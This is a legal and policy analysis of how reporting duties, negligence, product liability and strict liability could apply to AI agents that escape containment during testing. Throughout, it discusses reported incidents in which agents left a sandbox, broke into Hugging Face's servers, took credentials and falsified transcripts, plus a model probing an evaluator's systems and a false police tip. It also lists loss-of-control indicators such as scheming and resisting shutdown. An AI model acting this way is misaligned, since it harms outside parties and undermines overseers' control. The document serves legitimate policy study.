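The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The EU has a similar system with both compulsory and voluntary reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU system as evidence that a government can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

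AI developers could copy the practice of sharing warnings. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, it found the details of how members use the agreement unclear.

The aviation model fits badly when the reporter is a company. A pilot admits to a personal mistake and has a licence to lose, while a company may have saved time or money by skipping a precaution. The closest equivalent to the pilot is the engineer who misread an alert. Removing company names from reports wouldn't hide much, because so few companies train frontier models. Anyone in the field who read about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would know which company ran them.

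NASA's role is also hard to copy, because developers will report less to an agency that can fine them than to one that can't. In aviation, a separate board investigates crashes, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

### What cybersecurity does

Cyber-incident rules cover events more like containment failures, but they make the victim responsible for reporting. A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The security site Tech Jack Solutions lists the proposed deadlines as 72 hours for an attack and 24 hours for a ransom payment.

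Victims often don't know who attacked them. If these rules had applied to Hugging Face, its report would have described an unknown intruder. OpenAI could have identified the agents, provided their logs and switched them off. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent can also make unauthorised payments or move machinery without hacking anything.

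CIRCIA largely keeps reports out of court and stops regulators from punishing a company on the basis of its report alone. These protections are fair to a company that has just suffered a crime, but harder to justify for a company whose AI agents carried out the attack.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June, 13 days before OpenAI's agents began the July escape. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover. A developer would have seven days to report after it knew, or reasonably believed, that a covered model had done something the bill lists.

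The list includes attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorised access, whether or not they cause damage. The bill also requires reports of some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, even if the model has stayed within its limits.

A near-miss clause covers cases where a serious incident was reasonably likely and only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented it. It doesn't apply if the developer's own safeguards worked. The model's attempt might still be reportable under another part of the list. Reporting it would be useful because a safeguard that stops an agent at the last moment may fail the next time.

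Under the bill, developers wouldn't have to report behaviour that came solely from a test designed to produce it, as long as the model wasn't in public use and the behaviour didn't indicate how it would act if it were. This exception, like the similar one in SB 53, probably wouldn't cover the July escape or the attack on Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. The May escape looks reportable too. If the bill had been law and had covered the model, OpenAI's report would have been due by early June.

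The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for reporting an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The department would have 48 hours from receiving such a report to inform congressional leaders and certain committee chairs, and 30 days to pass on other reports. Developers that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

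Moran's bill gives developers extensive legal protections in return for reporting. Public-records laws wouldn't apply to the reports. Nobody could use a report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action, but they could use it to address a danger to national security or the public.

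Prosecutors and victims could still rely on evidence they obtained independently. A state could therefore subpoena OpenAI's logs, but if its investigators had already read the report, OpenAI would surely dispute whether the state had obtained the logs independently.

The bill doesn't require a developer to warn the victim, and it gives Commerce no clear power to stop a test. Moran has separately co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses shutdown. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the reporting bill's only sponsor and shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

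The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would shorten the deadline to 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies four reporting triggers in the bill, three of which require no harm. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also make the rules.

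### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. SB 53 already applies once training begins, so the main addition would be the duty to monitor. That would be an improvement, because a reporting deadline that starts on discovery achieves little if developers aren't monitoring for incidents.

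OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The July attack would qualify, but the visa applications would not, nor would an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring. An agent that shut down a power station but could not read any confidential files might not qualify either.

California's legislature ended its session ten days after the proposal, and the next session doesn't begin until 7 December. No amendment appears to have followed, so SB 53's loss-of-control provision still requires a death or injury.

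### When a report becomes an emergency

A government could receive a prompt and accurate report and still not know how to respond. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent way to escalate risks across developers' safety frameworks. They recommend that governments consider compulsory reporting and that developers agree on escalation procedures and practise them.

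The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a warning scale similar to those for terrorism. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, base it on seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its operators don't share
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
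- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

At level 0, nobody has observed any of these. At level 1 they appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 occasionally in real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

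The July incident could be level 1, because it came from a controlled test, or level 4, because the agents coordinated, took credentials, falsified some transcripts and caused expensive damage. The scale depends heavily on the difference between testing and real use, which a containment failure blurs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level the world has reached. Their scale is probably better for tracking a trend than for deciding quickly how to respond to a single report.

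Gruetzemacher deals only with catastrophes. The taxonomy separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. Governments can only try to prevent the impossible cases. The taxonomy divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental case, for example, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to supervise them. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

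Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Responses to an adversary have to escalate because an adversary can adapt. Gruetzemacher describes three classes of these responses, starting with closer monitoring and isolation, then shutting down networks, and finally cutting off power or production.

The taxonomy doesn't cover how to detect or verify a loss of control, so a government using it would need good reports. A reporting form should at least record whether the system is still running, whether it is adapting to attempts to stop it, and whether it could have left copies elsewhere. If officials lift emergency measures before finding those copies, the incident could start again.

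### A sample trigger

A reporting duty that borrows from these proposals could read:

> A frontier developer must report when it knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that an AI system in training, testing or use has taken a significant uninstructed action that (a) defeated a control meant to confine or oversee it, or (b) affected an outside person, account or computer without permission. The duty applies even if nobody suffered harm. It does not cover behaviour that a test was designed to produce and that stayed inside the test.

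The deadline could depend on how far the agent got. The table compares this rule with the two main proposals, assuming that each was in force and covered the model.

| Case | Sample trigger | AI Incident Reporting Act | OpenAI's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its sandbox, opens a public web page and does nothing else | Report within 15 days | Report within 7 days | Probably not covered |
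| The July incident | Report within 72 hours and warn Hugging Face at once | Report within 7 days | Covered |
| An agent enters a power grid's control system | Call the operator and an emergency desk at once; written report within 24 hours | Faster report, then 48 hours to inform Congress | Covered if confidential information is also at risk |

The sample rule would have helped most with the harmless escape in May. The government would have received a report by mid-June, though an official might have filed it without acting on it. A report on the July attack would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. No deadline would have helped during the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it.

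For the power grid, the duty to report has to start when the agent gets into the grid's systems, before anyone loses electricity. American utilities must already alert the Department of Energy within an hour of a cyberattack that interrupts the grid. But a utility may not know that the attacker is an AI agent, or which company can switch it off. If the developer can't show that it has stopped the agent, and the agent can reach something people's lives depend on, the government should treat the report as an emergency.

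### Objections to a wider duty

A regulator could receive far more reports than it can read. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had tens of thousands of episodes to examine by late September. Moran's bill is especially vulnerable to this problem because it covers even an attempt to deceive an evaluator. Limiting individual reports to significant actions would help, and developers could list minor ones in a quarterly table. *Beyond Predictable Paths* favours standard categories over narrative text, mainly to protect privacy. Standard categories would also make reports easier to sort, but an investigator may need the unusual details that don't fit them.

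A report explaining how an agent escaped could also help someone cause another escape. Software companies handle a similar problem by telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing the details after a fix. An AI developer could send the regulator a short notice and let inspectors examine the technical evidence on the company's premises. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends confidential channels, with partial public release as one way to keep companies accountable. The release has to be reasonably quick, or other developers will repeat the mistake before they hear about it.

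The incentive not to look is harder to remove. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that leaves the monitors off, and will create more evidence against itself. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as valuable to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit already relies on more than 80 losses of control that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted.

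Compulsory reporting doesn't guarantee reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with the duty to report bad reactions to vaccines. Companies can also miss incidents for months. In July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour reporting deadline that ran from discovery would still have left the police with the false tip for about two months.

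It would help to require developers to monitor for incidents and to start the reporting deadline when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection or credit for good faith. Moran's bill goes further and protects reports of every kind, including reports of attacks caused by the developer's own recklessness.

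A better compromise might be to protect prompt, honest reports only if the escape harmed nobody outside the company. This would resemble the aviation rule, which doesn't protect pilots after an accident. Employees who report in good faith should keep their protection either way. But a developer would then have the most to gain from silence after the worst incidents. A penalty of $2 million a day might not persuade a developer to report an incident if the report could expose it to billions in damages.

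## Negligence and product liability

Hugging Face's chief executive said in August that he had no plans to sue OpenAI. If he changed his mind, Hugging Face's lawyers would probably start with negligence, the ordinary civil claim for carelessness. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* also describes negligence as the most likely basis for lawsuits over escaped agents.

A negligence claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates people for that kind of harm. The claimant doesn't have to be a consumer, and the developer doesn't have to have intended the intrusion. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States.

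### How careful a test has to be

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage generally has a duty to take reasonable care, even towards strangers. Whether a developer was careless depends partly on what it could foresee. Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Showing that OpenAI could have foreseen its agents breaking into somebody's computers would probably be enough, and OpenAI had already seen an agent reach the internet in May. Foreseeability becomes easier to prove as incidents become more common, so the next developer whose agents break out will have a weaker defence than OpenAI.

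Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is its cost, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the resulting loss.

If monitoring a hacking test costs $200,000 and would remove a 5% chance of a $10 million break-in, leaving the monitors off is careless, because the expected loss is $500,000. With a possible loss of $50 billion, the same monitoring would be worth its cost even if the chance of an accident were only 1 in 250,000. In practice nobody knows these probabilities. But OpenAI already had suitable monitors, so it would struggle to argue that using them cost too much.

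No court has decided what reasonable care means when a company tests a dangerous model. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says negligence is harder to prove while safety norms are still emerging. OpenAI could again point to its rivals' accidents, but following industry practice doesn't rule out negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless.

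Some scholars would hold AI developers to a professional standard, as the law does with doctors. This could help developers, because customary practice carries much more weight in medical cases than in ordinary negligence cases.

A company's own safety framework can be useful evidence. Courts usually let juries consider internal rules but don't treat them as the legal standard, since that would punish companies for adopting stricter rules than the law requires. If California proves its allegation that OpenAI violated its own policies, a negligence claimant could use those policies to show that the company knew about the danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

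SB 53 might give published frameworks more legal force, because it requires large developers to follow them. In California, violating a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. OpenAI would reply that SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, not to protect a software company from cleanup costs. This argument is good in the July case, but it would fail if an escaped agent had killed 60 hospital patients.

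Hugging Face generally couldn't use OpenAI's August safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. The law excludes such evidence so that companies aren't afraid to fix things after an accident. But Hugging Face could use the improvements to show that better monitoring was feasible if OpenAI denied this.

### Linking the carelessness to the damage

Hugging Face can fairly easily show that OpenAI's agents entered its servers. It must also show that the careless part of OpenAI's conduct caused the break-in. If the carelessness was leaving the monitors off, Hugging Face must prove that the monitors would probably have prevented it.

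OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm in time, which helps the claim against it. OpenAI could answer that its staff might have misread the alert, as they did on 27 June. That would be an awkward defence, since misreading the alert would also be careless. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's security was inadequate, but in California this would reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim.

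Many scholars think AI systems are too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary rules on causation. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) calls this view "technological exceptionalism". Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is exaggerated. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without examining the driver's brain, and they can likewise judge a developer's tests, policies and release decisions without explaining every step inside a neural network. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

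Courts have also made causation easier to prove when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient followed instructions to take twice the maximum dose of a drug and developed a fatal lung disease. The appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it increases the risk of a certain accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

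Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove. If an agent did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a human, the claimant could take the case to a jury without more evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face hardly needs this rule, because OpenAI has published its missed alerts, but the rule would help a claimant far more against a developer that disclosed nothing.

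### Purely financial loss

The hardest part of Hugging Face's case would be the type of harm. Negligence law compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and for financial losses that result from them, but usually not for financial loss alone. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the charterers lost the use of the ship during the repairs. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim because the damaged ship belonged to someone else.

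This economic-loss rule limits the number of claims that can arise from one accident. After a gas storage field near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost trade. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' negligence claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

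Hugging Face could argue that its loss wasn't purely financial, since the agents compromised machines it then had to rebuild. OpenAI would reply that the hardware still worked and that the agents mostly copied information. Courts disagree on when altered software or data counts as damaged property. The rebuilt machines give Hugging Face a reasonable argument, but the cost of investigating what the agents read is harder to recover.

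Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database, destroys nothing and forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and security. Ramakrishnan argues that existing tort law gives the company no remedy, and proposes that courts recognise a new duty to guard against agents doing what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. In the database case, courts could borrow the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access without requiring that anyone at the developer intended the access.

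Judges have made similar exceptions before. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let fraud victims pursue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who cheated them, although their losses were purely financial. A developer that keeps running agents after they break the rules closely resembles an employer that ignores warnings about an employee, but no court has yet applied that reasoning to an escaped agent.

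In a larger disaster, the economic-loss rule could bar recovery for most of the damage. If an agent shut down a power grid, the families of patients who died could sue, as could a factory owner whose equipment broke, but a shop owner who only lost a week of sales probably couldn't.

### Product liability and a model that nobody sold

Product liability makes companies pay for injuries and property damage caused by defective products they sell or distribute. A product can have a design defect, inadequate warnings, or a manufacturing defect, where an individual item differs from the intended design. Some of these claims don't require carelessness, although many design and warning claims closely resemble negligence claims. Everyone in the commercial chain, from the manufacturer to the retailer, can be liable, and in California injured bystanders can also sue.

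In a California design-defect case, once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible. Under another test, the design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A failure-to-warn claim might apply if a developer knew its agent could bypass approval steps and sold it without telling buyers. A warning would help a hospital decide whether to install the agent, but it would do little to protect a stranger whose server the agent later attacked.

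American courts disagree on whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot proceed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Even if every AI model were a product, a product liability claim would still require that the model had been sold or otherwise distributed. This requirement excludes OpenAI's research model, and Ramakrishnan cites the July escape as an example of the gap. The gap also includes cases where a thief steals a model from a developer's servers and uses it to hurt people.

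A product liability claim over GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly stronger because OpenAI did release that model, though no customer received the test configuration that took part in the attack. A jury would also have to decide whether Sol's design was defective, when the more obvious problems were the sandbox and the missing monitors. Negligence fits those facts better because it covers how OpenAI ran the test.

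Product liability is easier to apply to an agent that customers already have. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The developer couldn't argue that the product had never reached a customer, but the person who lost the place would still have no injury or property damage to claim for.

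### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the dispute over software by expressly making it a product. It also makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, so it would not cover the July attack.

The directive also partly closes the gap for internal use. A "manufacturer" includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and "putting into service" includes the first commercial use in the EU of a product that was never on the market. If a developer used an unreleased model to do paid work at its Paris office and the model escaped, an injured person could have a claim. The developer could try to argue that there was no commercial use if it was only testing the model. If it ran the model only in the United States, it could rely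 on a defence for products that it neither marketed nor put into service in the EU.

Hugging Face could not claim under the directive in any case, because only natural persons can recover. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. A hobbyist could claim if an agent deleted their dataset, but merely copying it would cause no covered damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the company selling an agent is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

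For claims it does cover, the directive makes proof much easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows it is likely. The developer may rebut these presumptions.

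Businesses still depend on each country's ordinary liability rules. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made claims under those rules easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The July attack revived the debate. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers testing and development, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, says the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act can lead to fines, but it doesn't compensate a company whose servers an agent has broken into. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, says European businesses aren't fully protected when big AI companies run harmful experiments.

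### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The institute published a model bill for American states on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026) argues that the rules for cars, medicines and power tools should also apply to the most powerful AI systems.

Section 3 of Tsalidis's bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, defines a frontier model by its abilities rather than by computing power alone. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought and to cause death, serious harm or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. OpenAI's research model would probably qualify.

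Section 4 makes every frontier model a product, even if customers only access it over the internet. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

Section 5 treats the developer as the manufacturer. The developer can avoid that status only by proving that someone else substantially altered the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as such an alteration.

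Section 6 makes developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable if they helped cause the harm. A victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, which could then seek contributions from the others. Contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability would be void. Joint liability helps a victim who can't tell which company made the crucial mistake, but it could be harsh on small testing firms. Meta blamed one of its escapes on a configuration error by Irregular, an outside evaluator. If Irregular counted as a deployer because it operated the model, a victim might be able to demand the full amount from it.

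Section 7 matters most for containment. Courts deciding whether a model is defective would have to consider whether a person could have understood, directed and stopped it in time to prevent the harm. A shutdown button would not be enough if nobody could realistically use it before the harm occurred. Courts would also examine security, monitoring and testing before release. Developers would have to keep records for six years after deployment or release, and a court could infer that any missing records would have counted against the developer.

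These factors describe many of the failures in July, including the absent monitors. One of them favours testing control mechanisms under realistic conditions "rather than only in laboratory or sandbox settings". That makes sense for a shutdown system, but a developer could read it as a reason to give a dangerous model more access to the outside world.

The bill doesn't clearly cover internal use either. Its definition of a deployer includes a company using a model for its own purposes, which suggests the drafters wanted to cover internal use. But section 7 keeps each state's existing rules on defects, and the bill never expressly removes the requirement of a sale or distribution. A state could fix this by adding that the act applies "whether or not anyone has sold or distributed the model". It would also have to address purely financial loss, which the bill leaves to existing law. The institute's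 separate bill would instead impose liability without fault for catastrophic harm.

### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, a federal product-liability bill, in September 2025. It would let people sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill defines "design" to include training and testing, and "harm" to include financial injury, so it avoids two of the problems with existing law.

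The bill also defines a developer to include a company that builds AI for its own use. But claimants alleging a defective design must show that a safer alternative was available "at the time of sale or distribution", and the no-fault claim refers to the same moment. A model used only internally is never sold or distributed, so the bill seems to cover OpenAI's research model but make a design claim over it nearly impossible.

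Hugging Face might not be able to sue under the bill. Its section on lawsuits lists federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals, but not companies. Elsewhere the bill refers to harm to businesses, so a court would have to resolve the inconsistency.

The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this could raise concerns about fairness and due process. The Act would let states keep stronger protections. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action.

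California has already enacted a narrower law, AB 316, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore couldn't make that argument in a California negligence case. It could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, that its conduct didn't cause the loss or that Hugging Face was partly at fault. AB 316 also doesn't create a new cause of action, so the economic-loss rule would still apply to Hugging Face's claim.

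### Whether liability would discourage safety research

Like a reporting duty, liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, as Ramakrishnan warns. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test and report. AI developers face far fewer such requirements. Making them liable without proof of carelessness wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still have a reason to avoid creating evidence that their models cause harm.

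Negligence law gives developers some reason to test, because releasing a powerful model without checking it would be careless. A lawsuit over the July attack would challenge how OpenAI ran the test, not its decision to test. A developer that isolated its machines, kept the monitors on and stopped after the first escape would have a good defence.

That is a convincing answer to the fear that liability would end hacking tests, but it is less convincing on disclosure because a frank report can still help claimants. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts can't fix this by adjusting liability rules, and that the government or independent experts need the power to check developers' safety work before anyone is harmed.

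### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models raise a different objection. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run or change the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor those copies or switch them off, and a court applying section 7 of the Future of Life Institute's bill might treat both facts as signs of a defect. The bill also keeps the developer responsible for changes it should have known the release would allow. That could include the removal of safety training, a well-known problem with open models.

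The institute could reply that publishing the weights is a choice, and that a developer shouldn't benefit from making its model impossible to recall. Ramakrishnan raises another concern, that if liability depends only on causing harm, a developer may be safer releasing the weights. A developer that runs its own model keeps records that can connect it to an attack, while the victim of an attack that used an open model may never learn which model it was. A negligence claim at least lets a jury ask whether the release was reasonable, and weigh its benefits to researchers and small companies.

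The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a hobbyist who shares a model, but not necessarily a large company that releases one to attract customers. If a business builds an agent on a free model and the agent damages a hospital's equipment, the hospital could still sue the business for negligence, but a small business may not be able to pay.

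## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

A developer could isolate its test machines, keep its monitors running and still lose control of an agent through a software flaw nobody knew about. Under negligence law, the victim would bear the cost. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so the victim would only have to show that the agent caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

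Strict liability for escapes goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, who owned a mill in Lancashire, had hired contractors to build a reservoir. They came across disused mine shafts on the site and didn't seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. It approved the principle that anyone who collects something on their land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at their own risk. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

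A sandbox full of hacking agents resembles the reservoir in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, but English courts have kept that case's strict liability rule narrow. In *Read v. Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost her case because nothing had left the premises. In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords treated the rule as protection for people with rights in land. The rule would therefore be little use to a company whose main loss is the cost of checking its servers.

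### The American test

American courts turned *Rylands* into a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which older cases call ultrahazardous. Most courts rely on one of two summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Section 520 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for a judge to weigh. Some of these factors favor strict liability for tests of a model with strong hacking ability, and others weigh against it.

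1. A high degree of risk to people, land or possessions. Agents escaped often enough in 2026 to show a high risk of intrusion, but most of the intrusions exposed data or cost money, and it isn't clear that either counts as harm to a possession.
2. The likelihood that any harm will be great. The disclosed incidents did fairly little damage, so a claimant would need evidence of what the same model could do to a hospital or a power grid.
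3. Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the July agents in time, so care could probably have prevented that breach.
4. Whether the activity is in common use. Few organisations run such tests. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), the California Supreme Court held a fumigator strictly liable after poison gas from a basement injured a worker in a nearby pharmacy. Fumigators often used the gas, but the court reasoned that there were few fumigators.
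5. Whether the place is suitable. Blasting is more acceptable in a desert than in a city. For an AI test the equivalent is probably the network, so physically disconnected machines would be a better place than machines with a route to the internet.
6. Whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. This factor helps developers, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability before release.

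Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A claimant no longer has to argue about the value of testing, but the physical-harm requirement would exclude most of what happened in July. Ramakrishnan adds that the common-usage requirement will become harder to meet as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities.

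OpenAI would probably cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car had leaked a toxic chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the yard's operator spent nearly $1 million on decontamination. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law already covers carelessness. The same reasoning would probably defeat a strict-liability claim over the July incident. But to make this defense, OpenAI would have to argue that better precautions would have worked, which is what Hugging Face would need to prove in a negligence case.

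### The case for calling advanced AI ultrahazardous

Porcaro (2026), who teaches at Duke Law School, compares frontier models to dynamite in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. Mines and tunnels need blasting, but some debris may always land where nobody expected it. Porcaro argues that models are rapidly getting better at hacking and their safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk to other people's computers will remain however careful the developer is.

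Besides OpenAI, he cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which had just reported that a model it was testing tried to breach the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible task. This is useful evidence on the third factor because it suggests that the problem extends beyond one careless company.

Porcaro's rule might make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable for harm from a test or from ordinary use. Juries would no longer have to study cutting-edge research to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. He concedes that the case isn't a "slam-dunk", since courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage rather than data theft. He thinks that judges might extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack could cause physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt the rule themselves.

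Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability mainly because AI developers don't capture all the benefits of their work. If a developer must pay whenever someone misuses a chatbot's answer about safe doses of a medicine, it will train the model to refuse the question, and people who need the answer won't get it. An English judge gave the classic reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a steam-powered road engine. He said that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it.

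More recently, the economist Steven Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil have proposed keeping strict liability and subsidising activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to refuse that particular question. A subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to run.

This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against a rule limited to agents that escape from tests, because nobody loses useful medical advice when a hacking test stays in its sandbox. Developers don't get all the benefit of these tests, which also show outsiders what they need to defend against, so such a rule might lead developers to run fewer of them. But developers could also respond by isolating their machines better.

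Even a narrow strict liability rule must define which models it covers. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model is abnormally dangerous if it can attack infrastructure by itself, find flaws in complex code, or find them only in simple code. Any answer depends on how much harm the ability is likely to cause and whether its benefits justify that harm, which courts already consider in negligence cases. Negligence also gives claimants a reason to uncover what a developer knew. Under strict liability, they could win without finding this out, and the public would learn less.

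*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that different uses of AI and different harms need different rules, including strict liability for some. That seems more sensible than a single rule for all of AI. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill (2026) would leave negligence and product claims in place. Victims could bring class actions and would have six years to sue after discovering an injury. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force victims into private arbitration.

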